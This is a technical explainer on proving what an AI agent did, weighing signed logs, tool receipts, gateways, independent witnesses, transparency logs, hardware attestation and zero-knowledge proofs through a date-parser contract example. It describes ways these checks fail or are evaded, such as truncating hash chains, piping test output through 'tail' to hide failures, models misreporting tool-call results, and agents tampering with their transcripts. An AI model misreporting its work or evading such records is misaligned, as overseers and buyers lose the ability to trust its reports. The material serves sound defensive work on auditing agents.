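Settings that a customer of the build platform can choose need a separate check. In the parser's build, one such setting might switch off date validation. SLSA requires only a best effort to list libraries, even at Build Level 3, the highest level for builds, so a build could use the calendar library without listing it.

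SLSA also distinguishes builds on GitHub's machines from builds on a customer's own machines, because some recipients don't trust the customer's machines. If the operator builds the package on its own machine, the provenance is again the operator's account of the build.

Even a well-designed format depends on other systems to supply its facts. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations*, a guide for users of the build tool Bazel, explains that no single system has all the facts needed for SLSA provenance. The build tool has the list of steps that ran, the file store has the finished bytes, and the automation service has the identity of whoever started the build.

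A buyer may not want to examine all this evidence, or the operator may not be allowed to show it. In either case, a third party can check the evidence and sign an SLSA *verification summary*, which names the artifact, the policy applied, the time and a result of "PASSED" or "FAILED". For the parser, a testing company could read the confidential log, apply the acceptance rules with digest P, and give the buyer only the summary.

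The summary can optionally list digests of the evidence the company used, so that an auditor can later confirm which files the company examined. The format requires an address for the policy but not a digest. The buyer should ask for a digest of the policy as well, because the text at an address can change.

A standard summary reports SLSA levels, which measure how well the build was protected. A package can reach the highest level and still have bugs, such as accepting 29 February 2023 as a valid date. A verifier may define its own result labels, such as one for "contract met", but the buyer then needs to know exactly what that label means.

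### Three other drafts for agents' actions

Farley's format, known as Acta, mainly records permission. A program between the agent and its tools signs a receipt that gives the tool's name, the decision to allow or refuse the call, and the time. An "allow" receipt for the shell does not show that the tests ran, let alone passed. The receipt can optionally include a digest of the tool's input or output. Farley also defines a "task_completed" event. It has fields for the agent and its team but none for an artifact or a test result, so on its own it is little more than a signed version of the agent's "done" message.

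*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), another individual draft, puts the whole conversation under one signature, including messages, tool inputs, tool outputs and any available model reasoning. Changing a recorded result such as "1 test failed" would invalidate the signature. The record can name a commit, but this is the commit at the time of the session and may predate the fix.

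The envelope also has a short summary with the session's dates and the agent's vendor, so software can sort records without opening them. The signature does not cover this summary. A program that reads only the summary could therefore display altered dates next to a valid signature.

Msebenzi's format chains signed records of single actions, including failed ones. For a shell command, it signs the command, the folder and, optionally, the exit code, which is normally zero if the command succeeded. It has no field for the printed output or a digest of it. The record can mislead a buyer when the agent shortens the output, as in `run-tests --all | tail -1`, which prints only the last line. A shell normally returns the exit code of the last program, here `tail`, so the record can show zero even if a test failed, though anyone who reads the signed command can see the shortcut.

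Msebenzi requires the verifier to return one of three verdicts. "INVALID" means the verifier found the key, but the record failed a check against it, such as the signature check. "UNVERIFIABLE" means the verifier could not complete the check, for example because it could not find the key or a record was missing from the chain. A buyer might dispute the delivery if the verdict is "INVALID", and ask for the missing key or file if it is "UNVERIFIABLE". An empty log can never be valid under these rules, whereas the AIVS procedure would pass one with "all 0 rows verified".

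| Format | What it signs about a test run | Is "1 failed" changed to "0 failed" detectable? | Does it identify the commit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIVS (Stone) | Tool, time, cost and position in the log | No | No |
| Test result (in-toto) | Result and lists of tests | Yes | Yes, by digest |
| Acta (Farley) | Permission to use the tool | Only with the optional digest of the output | Not in a required field |
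| Conversation record (Birkholz and colleagues) | Full input and output | Yes | Optionally |
| evidence.action (Msebenzi) | Command and optional exit code | Not in the printed output, which it omits | No, only digests of single files |

The third column covers only changes made after signing. Preventing a false result from being signed requires something outside the format, such as secure hardware that limits what the signer can record.

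For the parser, the in-toto test result fits the contract best because it identifies the commit and the tests. It does not record how the agent worked, so a buyer who wants to know whether the agent deleted a test along the way also needs a session log.

### Removing secrets without breaking the signature

A session log may contain passwords or a customer's data. AIVS replaces the value of any input whose name contains a word such as "password", "token" or "key". Because the rule checks only input names, it misses passwords printed in the output and passwords typed inside a shell command if the input is named "command". It also replaces the value of a harmless input named "keyboard".

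If the signature covers the full text, as in the format by Birkholz and colleagues, the operator has to remove secrets before signing, because any later change invalidates the signature. Signing a digest instead keeps the text private only if nobody can guess the text. For example, anyone who has the digest of a four-digit code could find the code by trying all 10,000 possibilities.

Farley offers an optional method that avoids both problems. The signer adds a salt, a random value of at least 16 bytes, to each field and then builds a Merkle tree:

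leaf = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ canonical JSON of name, salt and value)

parent = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 stop anyone from presenting a parent as a leaf. The signature covers only the root of the tree. Suppose a record has the fields "command", "failed", "log" and "passed", with leaves a, b, c and d in that order. To reveal only the number of failures, the operator sends the name "failed", the value 0 and its salt, along with a and the parent of c and d. The buyer computes b from the name, value and salt, then uses a and the parent of c and d to check b against the signed root. The log stays private because its salt makes guessing its contents impractical.

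Each leaf includes its field's name, so the operator cannot take a zero from a field called "skipped" and present it as the number of failures. But the operator still chooses which fields to reveal, and could show "224 passed" while hiding "1 failed". The contract should list the fields the operator must reveal, and the verifier should treat a missing one as missing evidence. If the operator withholds the log, the buyer can confirm that the signed record includes something in its place, but cannot search the log for a deleted test.

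## Who signs the record, and what public logs add

Whoever holds a signing key can sign a false test result, so the value of a signature depends on what the signer could see and what it could have made up. Four parties could sign records of the parser job:

| Signer | What it can observe | What it can fake |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's runtime, the program that carries out the model's tool calls | Every call it carries out, with full input and output | Any record, because the operator controls it |
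| The operator's gateway, a separate program between the agent and its tools | Calls that pass through it, but not other work on the host | Any record, because the operator controls it too |
| The service that received the call | The request and what the service did with it | Records of calls to itself |
| An independent witness | Traffic at the points it watches | Its own account of that traffic |

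### Receipts from the agent's runtime

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that catches models misreporting their own tool calls. When the model requests a call, the runtime carries it out and writes a receipt with the tool's name, digests of the input and output, the number of results, some extracted facts and the time. The runtime protects the receipt with HMAC, a shared-key authentication code, using a key that the model never sees.

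In its answer, the model names the receipt behind each factual claim and marks whether it read the fact in the output or inferred it. A checker looks up the receipt, recomputes the code and compares the claim with the record. If the model writes "225 tests passed" and the receipt records 224, the checker reports a mismatch.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated responses in four languages, of which 1,200 contained inserted errors. It detected 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. The check added less than 15 milliseconds per response. The inserted errors followed simple patterns, such as changing "3 emails" to "5 emails", so real mistakes may be harder to catch. The method also depends on the model supplying the required labels, which Claude did in about 92% of responses and open-weight models did in 85%. The system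 treats an unlabeled response as having no evidence.

The receipt has a gap like the one in AIVS. In Basu's formula, the code covers the receipt's identifier, the tool's name, the two digests and the time. The code doesn't cover the number of results, although Basu states that changing this number would invalidate the signature. Anyone who can edit the stored receipt could therefore change the number, and only comparing the receipt with the full output would reveal the change.

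These receipts protect a user from the model, but they don't protect the buyer from the operator. Anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one, as with any shared-key code, so the receipts would not convince an auditor. A public-key signature would solve that problem, but the operator would still control the runtime that signs the receipts.

### The operator's gateway

A gateway moves the record out of the agent's reach. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) lists gateways as one of four places to intercept an agent's calls, along with the agent's own code, the operating system and the software vendor's platform. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* (2026) runs away from the agent's host and adds a numbered, hash-chained row for every decision to allow or refuse a call. The gateway can later erase the contents of old rows without breaking the chain, because the row hashes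 cover only digests and decisions.

In the Hugging Face attack, agents tried to tamper with their transcripts. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) later argued that evidence should not rest only on records that agents can change.

A gateway does not protect the buyer from the operator, who can rewrite the whole chain undetected unless someone else has a copy of its latest hash saved before the rewrite.

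Most existing receipt systems have the same weakness. Figuera's *Notarized Agents* compares seven of them with Sello, the system it proposes. In six, the signer is the agent, its platform, or a proxy or gateway that typically belongs to the operator. In the seventh, Signet, the tool server signs its responses with its own key, yet the paper's table marks Signet as lacking signatures by the receiving service, without explaining why.

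### Sello: the service signs

In Sello, the service that receives a call signs the record of that call. A bank would sign for a payment, and a test service would sign for a test run. This helps only if the service is independent of the operator. When an agent runs tests in a shell on the operator's host, the host receives the call, and its signature proves no more than the operator's would. The parser's tests therefore have to run on an outside service, such as the one named in the contract.

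Sello is designed for an agent's owner. In the parser job, the buyer can take that role by giving the agent a token that authorizes it to use the test service. The process then runs as follows:

1. **Token.** The token contains the buyer's public encryption key and a list of logs, and its issuer has signed it. If the agent substitutes another encryption key, the signature fails.
2. **Call.** The agent presents the token. The test service checks the signature, reads the buyer's key from the token, and runs the tests or refuses.
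3. **Receipt.** The service records the type of action, digests of the input and output, a status of "success", "error" or "denied", and the time.
4. **Encryption.** The service encrypts this record so that only the buyer can read it.
5. **Signature.** The service signs the encrypted record together with a readable header, which names the service's key, the log's address and the digest of the token.
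6. **Log entry.** The service sends the result to a public log, which returns a Merkle proof that the log contains it.
7. **Retrieval.** The buyer computes the token's digest and asks each log for matching entries. For each one, the buyer checks the log's address and the Merkle proof, gets the service's public key from a registry, checks the signature and decrypts the record.

The operator cannot forge a receipt without the service's key, and deleting the host's logs does not remove anything from the public log.

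"Success" in the receipt means only that the call worked, even if a test failed. The receipt also includes only a digest of the test report, so the buyer needs to get the report itself from somewhere else. Sello allows extra fields, so the test service could add the commit's digest and the number of failures.

An operator can also hide failed runs from retrieval by token if it can get a second token for the same service. It can use that token for the runs it expects to fail, and the buyer's search will miss those receipts because they have a different token digest.

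Signing takes little time or storage. On a laptop, Figuera measured a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. Each receipt is 467 bytes, however large the input. Checking 100,000 receipts as a batch would take about 32 seconds of processor time. The measurements used a mock log inside the same program, so they leave out network delays. In practice, a service could answer the agent first and send the receipt to the log afterwards.

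An empty log could mean that the agent did nothing, that it used services without Sello, or that a service chose not to report a call. Figuera suggests that selected services could send regular signals during a session, so an interruption would be noticeable, but has not worked out the details.

A service could collude with the operator and sign a false receipt. If the real action would have involved a second service, the buyer might notice that the second service has no matching receipt. A service could also sign an old event again to make it look new. To catch this, the owner's software merges receipts that have the same key, token, action, input, output and time to the second. This could hide a real error. If an agent paid the €400 invoice twice in the same second and the bank gave identical answers, the owner would see one payment.

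The biggest obstacle is that services have no reason to sign. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and suggests three things that might change this: regulation, payment systems that settle only calls with receipts, and customers willing to pay more for such calls. The parser's buyer has an easier task because the contract can name a test service that signs its results.

### Independent witnesses

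*Hearsay* (2026) surrounds the agent's harness, the software that runs the agent, with a witness that takes no part in the work. The harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so the witness records both kinds of traffic in its own ledger. It chains each row to the previous one, and a public service timestamps the latest row. A program compares this ledger with the harness's log to find events that the log omits, as well as events that appear only in the log because they were invented or rewritten.

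*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a test with 28 inserted omissions and inventions. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none, while the outside ledger flagged all 28. The automatic comparison matters because readers given the ledger answered questions about the run no better than before. Most of what they cited from it was the agent's own words, and the ledger can show that the agent wrote them but not that they are true.

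The witnesses in *HANSARD* (2026) number their records separately for each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents, so a missing record leaves a visible gap in the sequence. The numbering can't reveal missing records for channels that have no witness.

If the operator also runs the witness, the buyer still has to trust the operator. In *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, Toraman (2026) proposes that the verifier determine how two signers are related, without relying on a signer's own claim to be independent. The signers may share a key, an administrator or an organization, belong to separate organizations, or have an unknown relationship. None of the software that Toraman reports on can yet establish that two signers belong to separate organizations.

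### Why a signed log cannot show that it is complete

Zhao proves that a log written by the party under audit cannot show that it is complete. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every email its agent sent. In one possible history, the agent sent emails *a* and *b*, both with approval. In another, it also sent *c* without approval and left *c* out of its log. The log, its signatures, its hash chain and any outside copy of its latest hash are identical in both histories. An auditor who sees only these records has to give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

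Publishing the log does not change this, because the firm would publish the same entries whether or not *c* existed. The auditor needs a record from someone else that would show *c*.

In Zhao's worked example, the agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway lists four. The gateway's list reveals the discrepancy, but it doesn't show whether the agent sent the fourth email, because a person may have used the same account. The verdict on that email is therefore "undecidable".

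Another email in the example went out after someone clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window. The firm's policy requires an approval from a separate authorization server, and that server's complete log has no approval for this email. This disproves the claim that a person approved every email. To support the claim, an auditor would need to match every email in the gateway's log to an approval. Zhao therefore recommends that each deployment name a second writer for every kind of consequential action.

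No outside party can record parser test runs that the operator made in private. The buyer can ask for a narrower claim, such as "these are all the runs on commit D at the test service". The test service is then the second writer.

### What a public log proves

A transparency log is an append-only public record that lets others detect altered or removed entries. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out an internet standard for such logs, known as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust).

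For the parser, the test service would sign a statement about commit D and send it to a log. The log's operator checks the signature, checks the statement against its published admission rules, adds the statement to the log and returns a signed proof of inclusion. SCITT calls this proof a "receipt", but "log proof" is clearer because it differs from a receipt for an agent's action.

A log proof shows that the log accepted this exact statement from this signer, not that the statement is true. Because signers can register some statements and hold back others, the standard advises relying parties to accept a statement only if they can find a log proof from a log they trust. If they follow this advice, the operator can't use an unlogged passing result but can still keep a failed run out of the log. Statements may also appear in the log in a different order from the one in which the signers made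 them.

The log's operator could be dishonest. Suppose the test service registers a failed run on commit D and then a pass. The operator could show an auditor both entries but show the buyer a version with only the pass. Each version has its own Merkle root, and the log proofs each reader receives are valid against the root that reader was given. The standard calls this equivocation and forbids it, but neither the auditor nor the buyer can detect it alone.

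A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log extends an older one. In the four-record Merkle tree described earlier, the root is H(p ‖ q). When the log held only the first two records, its root was p. A buyer who saved p needs only q from the log to compute H(p ‖ q) and compare it with the new root. If the log had replaced one of the first two records, it could not supply a q that gives the new root.

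This protects one reader over time. To catch a log that shows them different histories, the buyer and the auditor have to compare roots or rely on outside parties who countersign each new root, as Sello does. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines a format for both inclusion and consistency proofs, but SCITT requires only inclusion proofs. Toraman warns that a log proof from the operator shows only that an entry was in the version the log served.

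Even a log with a single history can give incomplete search results. If 20 entries match the buyer's token, the log can return only 10, all with valid proofs. Figuera suggests that the log could sign a statement that the results are complete, the buyer could download the whole log, or services could register their receipts in several logs. The log that Sello's first version uses may not support searches by token digest.

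### Records cut from the end of a chain

Toraman's draft applies SCITT to agents, using a hash chain with one signed record per action. Removing a record from the middle breaks the chain, but removing records from the end does not, because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) explains for its own audit log, the first part of a valid chain is also a valid chain. Suppose the operator's records are:

```
0   edit parser
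1   save commit D
2   tests on D: all passed
3   tests on D: 1 failed
```

If the operator deletes record 3, the other three still pass every check. To detect the deletion, the buyer needs a checkpoint, a separately signed note with the chain's name, the number and hash of its latest record, and the time. A checkpoint made after record 3 would show that the delivered chain ends too early.

But the operator can withhold that checkpoint, or send an older one, made after record 2, that matches the shortened chain. In Toraman's draft, checkpoints never expire, and their signers choose the time written on them. The buyer therefore needs a recent checkpoint from someone other than the operator.

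Unless the buyer also has a list of which keys belong to which agent, the holder of any key the buyer trusts could sign a checkpoint certifying the shortened chain.

A verifier without a usable checkpoint must report that it could not determine whether the end of the chain is missing, rather than report that nothing is missing. If a checkpoint and the chain disagree, the verifier reports the conflict without concluding that someone deleted entries, since the signer may have made an error or kept two histories.

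### Authorized, reported and done

Even a complete chain can mislead a buyer about what happened outside the host. Toraman separates three claims, which for the €400 invoice would be:

- **Authorized:** a named person approved this exact payment before it was made.
- **Reported:** the bank's system answered that the payment had succeeded.
- **Occurred:** the money reached the supplier's account.

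Toraman's third claim is about physical effects, such as a machine moving an object, but the same distinction applies to money. Each claim can be true while another is false, as when an agent makes a payment that nobody approved. A shared digest can show that three records are about the same payment, but not that any of them is true.

A receipt in Toraman's format establishes none of the three. Its status "EXECUTED" means only that the agent's side sent or attempted the action. The approver's name is just text that the signer entered, and the named approver may never have seen the request.

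Someone still has to decide whether the evidence is enough. Toraman's draft gives this job to an "Evidence Verifier" but doesn't define the role or a format for the approval and outcome records the verifier would read, its list of trusted parties, or its verdict. So no one can claim that a program conforms to the role, and the parser's buyer has to put the decision rules in the completion contract.

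The software also does not fully implement the rest of the draft. The reference program does not yet write the header fields that a SCITT log requires, and no one has published a reproducible demonstration of registering one of these records with an outside log.

### Backdating and stolen keys

The buyer's contract accepts a test result for up to 24 hours, but the time in a record is usually whatever the signer wrote. A dishonest signer can backdate a record to hide a missed deadline or put a new date on an old result.

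A trusted timestamp prevents backdating. An outside authority receives a digest of the record, adds the current time and signs both, without seeing the record. Brömme points out that this shows only that the record existed no later than that time. An operator could have a month-old test result stamped today, so the timestamp alone does not prove that the result is recent.

The buyer also needs evidence that the record is not too old. A record that contains the contract's digest C cannot be older than the contract. For a tighter limit, the buyer can send the test service a new random number and require it in the signed result. Then

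time the buyer sent the number ≤ time the service signed ≤ time on the outside timestamp.

The buyer still has to trust the service to run the tests again instead of signing an old result with the new number.

A public log can also supply the outside time, because it records when each entry was added. Figuera uses that time to deal with stolen keys. Suppose a thief copies the test service's key on Tuesday, and the service revokes the key at noon on Thursday. On Friday, the thief signs a false pass and dates it Monday. A buyer who relied on the date in the record would accept it. Under Sello's rule, the buyer compares the log's time, Friday, with the revocation time and rejects the record. Receipts logged before Thursday noon remain valid.

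Under this rule, a forgery that the thief logged on Wednesday also remains valid. The service could set the revocation time back to Tuesday, but buyers would then reject every genuine receipt logged since. Buyers would also reject a genuine receipt that the service signed before the revocation but sent to the log too late. They may use a saved copy of the key registry for up to 24 hours, so they can miss a recent revocation. The rule also depends on the log's timestamps being accurate.

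Birkholz and colleagues leave revocation out of the SCITT standard. If a thief steals the log's key, the log may return to its state before the theft and continue with a new key. Toraman does not define revocation either, and does not let an agent change keys within a chain, so an operator who replaces a key has to start a new chain. A buyer who doesn't know there are two chains could receive only the chain without the failed test.

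## Proving which software ran on the host

The contract for the date parser names a test service that signs its results with a key, K. If an intruder takes over the service's machine and replaces the test program with one that always prints "0 failed", the machine will sign that result with K. The buyer's verifier will accept it, because a valid signature shows only that something on the machine used the key. Keeping K in a secure chip would stop the intruder from copying it, but the intruder could still use the chip to sign false results.

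*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) gives the example of an operator who has promised to run a particular audited model. If the operator swaps in another model or disables a safety filter, the agent's runtime still produces correctly signed records. Haddadi (2026) similarly notes that someone with enough control over the machine, such as a compromised cloud operator, can silently bypass software defenses. The buyer therefore needs evidence from a part of the machine that the operator's software cannot rewrite.

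### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation gets this evidence from hardware. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip that records which software a machine started and signs that record with its own key. A trusted execution environment (TEE) also shields running code and its memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. AMD, Intel, Arm and Nvidia make chips with TEEs.

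The Internet Engineering Task Force published a general design for remote attestation as RFC 9334. In it, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, separate the machine that produces evidence, the verifier that judges it and the relying party that acts on the verdict. For the parser's test service, the process has four steps:

1. **Measure.** Each program computes the digest of the next one before starting it. Startup code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system, and the operating system measures the test program.
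2. **Sign.** The chip signs these measurements with a key that exists only inside the hardware.
3. **Appraise.** The verifier checks that the manufacturer has vouched for the key, then compares the measurements with reference values, the digests it expects from the approved software.
4. **Decide.** The verifier signs its verdict, and the buyer applies its own rules to decide whether that verdict is good enough.

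A TPM keeps the measurements in registers. During startup, software cannot write a chosen value into a register, only extend it:

new value = H(old value ‖ digest of the next program).

Starting from a register of zeros, the three programs give

r₁ = H(0 ‖ bootloader), r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ operating system), r₃ = H(r₂ ‖ test program),

where each name stands for that program's digest. If the intruder has replaced the test program, r₃ is wrong. The fake program can extend the register again, but it has no practical way to reach the expected value.

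Nothing measures the read-only startup code, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer's claims about it. The TPM records the digests that other software gives it but doesn't inspect the programs, so each program has to be measured before it measures the next.

The verdict can reach the buyer in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the test service gets a signed verdict from the verifier and shows it to any buyer who asks. In the background-check model, the service sends its evidence to the buyer, who forwards it to a verifier. A later auditor can check a passport with only the verifier's public key, while a background check may reveal details of the service's machine to the buyer. The buyer can also run its own verifier. The verdict proves little if the operator controls the verifier.

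### A one-time challenge

An intruder could save signed measurements from before the attack and present them afterwards. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a new random number like the one the buyer can require in a test result, and the chip signs it together with the measurements. Saved measurements carry an old nonce, so they fail the check.

A matching nonce shows that the signature is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that the measurements may be much older, because the machine may have made them at startup. Suppose the test service's machine starts cleanly on Monday, and on Tuesday an intruder alters a program that is already running. On Wednesday the chip can sign a new nonce together with Monday's measurements, and every check will pass. A signed timestamp would not solve this, and many TEEs have no trustworthy clock of their own.

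The problem is worse when the host runs an agent with shell access, because the agent may keep installing packages and running new code. In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) propose gathering evidence throughout the run. They divide it into three layers: the platform (hardware and firmware), the image (the application as delivered) and the runtime (what the kernel and running programs are doing). Each layer gets a verdict of pass, alert or fail.

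Checking the runtime can mean examining gigabytes of memory, some of it private. Spina and colleagues therefore place the checking program inside or next to the protected environment, so that only its signed verdict leaves. Their framework, a public review draft from May 2026, sets requirements for such systems and leaves the implementation to others.

### Tying a result to the measured machine

Attesting the machine does not yet prove anything about the test result. An operator could attest one clean machine and run the tests on another. Sokolov addresses this by putting both facts under one signature. When a TPM signs its register values, in what is called a quote, it can include a small amount of extra data:

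quote = Sign(chip's key; register values, extra data).

Sokolov derives the extra data from the digest of the agent's recorded outcome and the verifier's nonce. If someone later replaces the outcome, the new one won't match the quote.

To test this, Sokolov ran an emulated TPM, a program called swtpm, on a single workstation. A simulated startup filled four registers, one of which held a made-up digest standing in for the AI model. The agent's record was also synthetic. A small verifier checked the signature, the nonce and the register values, with these results:

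| What the verifier received | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected register values and the current nonce | Attested |
| A different digest in the model's register | Contested |
| An old quote in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome with a valid quote | Rejected before any verdict |

"Contested" means that the signature was valid but the software was not what the operator had claimed. Sokolov keeps this separate from whether someone authorized the action, so a record can be both "authorised" and "contested". That combination would reveal an operator who had authorization for the action but had swapped the model.

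The experiment shows that the protocol works, but it offers no hardware protection, because whoever controls the workstation also controls the emulator and its key. It also tests only forgery after signing. Even a real TPM does not check whether the extra data are true, so malicious software with access to the signing key could submit the digest of a false outcome for signing. For the parser, the binding helps only if the measured test program produces the result itself and no other program can request a quote in its name. A TEE makes this easier, because code inside the protected environment can supply the data.

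### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open format that combines attestation with other facts about an agent's run. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential-computing software, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. On 25 August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it would take over the format's governance.

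The sample record in AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* (2026) is for an agent that processes payments. In shortened form, it contains:

```
iat                time of issue
subject            the agent's identity
model              provider, name, version, digest of the weights
runtime            AMD SEV-SNP; measurement; source of reference values
policy             digest of the rules; version; mode "enforce"
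data_class         "confidential"
tool_transcript    digest of the tool-call record; 3 calls
build_provenance   SLSA level, builder, digest
appraisal          "affirming"; the verifier and its policy
transparency       address of the public log entry
cnf                a public key
```

Most of these fields come from existing standards. The envelope is an Entity Attestation Token, a standard way to package claims about a device or program. RATS defines the roles, EAR defines the format of the verifier's verdict, and SPIFFE provides the agent's identity. SLSA covers the build, and SCITT covers the transparency log entry.

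AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026) is a gateway that produces these records. It runs in a TEE and checks each call an agent makes through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. According to *Hardware-attested MCP runtime*, the hardware's report includes the digest of the gateway's rules before any code runs, so the operator cannot quietly replace the rules, as it could on an ordinary gateway. The buyer should still check the record's policy mode, because the sample record has "enforce" but the gateway's quick-start configuration has "advisory", which suggests the gateway would report forbidden calls without blocking them.

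In Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, says wide adoption would let people prove what AI agents "actually did". The record proves less than that to the parser's buyer. The sample has no field for a contract, a delivered commit or a test result. The transcript may contain some of this, but the record holds only the transcript's digest, so the operator has to supply the transcript separately. Like any gateway, cMCP also misses calls that bypass it.

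A verifier also has to compare the fields with one another. In the sample, the time of issue corresponds to 23 June 2025, but the log entry's name contains the date 23 June 2026. The mismatch is probably a mistake in the sample, but in a real record it would be a reason to reject the evidence.

AgenTrust released version 0.1 of TRACE in June 2026 as a developer preview and warned that later versions might break compatibility. Version 0.2 is planned, but the Linux Foundation's August announcement mentioned no release after 0.1. The announcement reported nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, which does not show how many organizations use TRACE or check its records. It also named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mention of the coalition from their statements.

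### Flawed chips and faulty programs

Attestation depends on the key inside the chip. Anyone who extracts that key can sign measurements for software that never ran. The Agentic AI Foundation cites a DDR5 interposer that costs less than $1,000, a device that sits between a computer's memory and its motherboard and can observe the data passing between them.

Using such a device requires physical access to the machine, which an operator with its own servers already has. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may reasonably trust a machine on its owner's premises but not the same model in someone else's hands. The parser's buyer should therefore prefer a test service whose machines the operator cannot physically access over the operator's own machines, even if both have identical chips.

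Sokolov argues that hardware attestation shifts the need for trust rather than removing it. The buyer also has to trust the manufacturer, since an attacker who compromises how the factory handles keys could forge evidence.

If the operator supplies the reference values, it can list the digest of its own rigged test program as the expected one. The buyer therefore needs a digest from an independent party that has examined the source code and linked it to the compiled program. The provenance records described earlier can help establish that link.

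Approved software can still do the wrong task, such as running tests that miss the bug in the parser. Measurements of the agent's host can identify the agent's software and the model, if the operator includes it. They don't show whether the agent understood the issue or fixed the right file.

### Proving the computation itself

A zero-knowledge proof is a piece of data showing that a computation produced a stated output. It can keep some of the inputs secret, and it does not depend on a trusted chip. The prover does a lot of extra work so that the verifier can check the result quickly.

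To prove which AI model produced an answer, the operator first publishes a commitment c, a fingerprint of the model's weights W. It then proves this statement:

there is a W with commit(W) = c and Model(W, prompt) = answer.

This proof would catch an operator who charged for a large model and ran a small one, without revealing the weights. But it would not show that the model's answer is true. If the agent wrote "all tests pass" without running a test, the proof would still be valid, because the model did write those words.

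A proof of the test run would be more useful to the parser's buyer. If s is the source code, the statement is

there is an s with H(s) = D and Test(s, T, E) = "0 failed".

D, T and E are the digests in the contract. The proof would also have to show that the test files match T and the environment matches E. The operator could then prove that the code passes the tests before handing it over, and the buyer would not have to trust the operator's machine.

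Proof software turns a computation into a long list of equations. For example, y = a × b + c becomes t = a × b and y = t + c. Proving that all the equations hold takes much more work than the original computation, so researchers look for shortcuts. One useful fact is that checking a matrix product takes fewer steps than computing it. Suppose someone claims that

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), AB = (19 22; 43 51),

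with a semicolon between rows. Instead of multiplying A by B, the checker picks a random vector, say v = (1, 1). It first computes Bv = (11, 15) and then A(Bv) = (41, 93). The claimed product times v gives (41, 94), so the claim is wrong. A single vector can miss an error, but a random choice from a large enough range makes that very unlikely.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a shortcut for proving that an a × n input was correctly multiplied by an n × b weight matrix. Direct multiplication takes a × n × b multiplications, while the number of equations in the proof grows in proportion to a × n + n × b. For a = 100 and n = b = 1,000, the first expression equals 100 million and the second equals 1.1 million. The prover can also reuse its proof about the weight matrix for later inputs, and the final proof stays the same size however deep the model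 is.

### What proofs cost

According to published results, the computation needed to prove inference has fallen quickly, mostly for small models. *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a researcher's summary of a talk, compares recent results with those of three years earlier. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, reports measurements of a 2025 system on GPT-2, a 2019 model with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The figures here for larger models come from two secondary sources, dcolley's *Verifiable AI Inference* (2026) and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

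| Model | Year | Time to produce the proof | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | About 2023 | 3,600 seconds per token | *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* |
| 13 billion parameters | 2024 | About 15 minutes | dcolley |
| GPT-2 | 2025 | Under 25 seconds per inference | Qu and colleagues |
| Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 2025 | 150 seconds per token on one processor core | noze |
| GPT-2 | 2026 | 1.5 seconds per token | *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* |

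A token is a word or part of a word. The systems ran on different hardware and some figures cover more than one token, so the rows do not form a ranking. The Llama-3 figure is especially uncertain because its source, a preprint, does not describe the experimental setup, according to noze.

As a rough guide, if an agent wrote 100,000 tokens while fixing the parser, proving them at 150 seconds each would take one core about 174 days. More processors would shorten the wait, and proving many tokens in one batch reduces the work per token. In August 2026 the company Attestable announced that it had made such proofs practical. Its early results came from a single Nvidia H100 processor, were limited to 16,000 tokens, and used whole numbers instead of the usual decimal arithmetic in matrix multiplications.

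Proving a short check takes much less work because the check involves far less computation. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 8 billion multiplications for each token. A program can decide whether 2023 is a leap year with at most three divisions, by 4, 100 and 400.

It also helps if the check always gives the same output for the same input. Models often choose tokens at random, so a proof has to fix the random numbers. The order of operations can also change the result of decimal arithmetic. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics chip may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. A date check with whole numbers avoids both problems.

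An agent's run also depends on things outside the model, such as web pages, shell commands and replies from a bank. A proof of the model's computation takes these as inputs without showing that they are genuine. To cover the shell commands, the proof would have to include every program they started. For a web page or a payment, the buyer would still need a signed record from the service involved.

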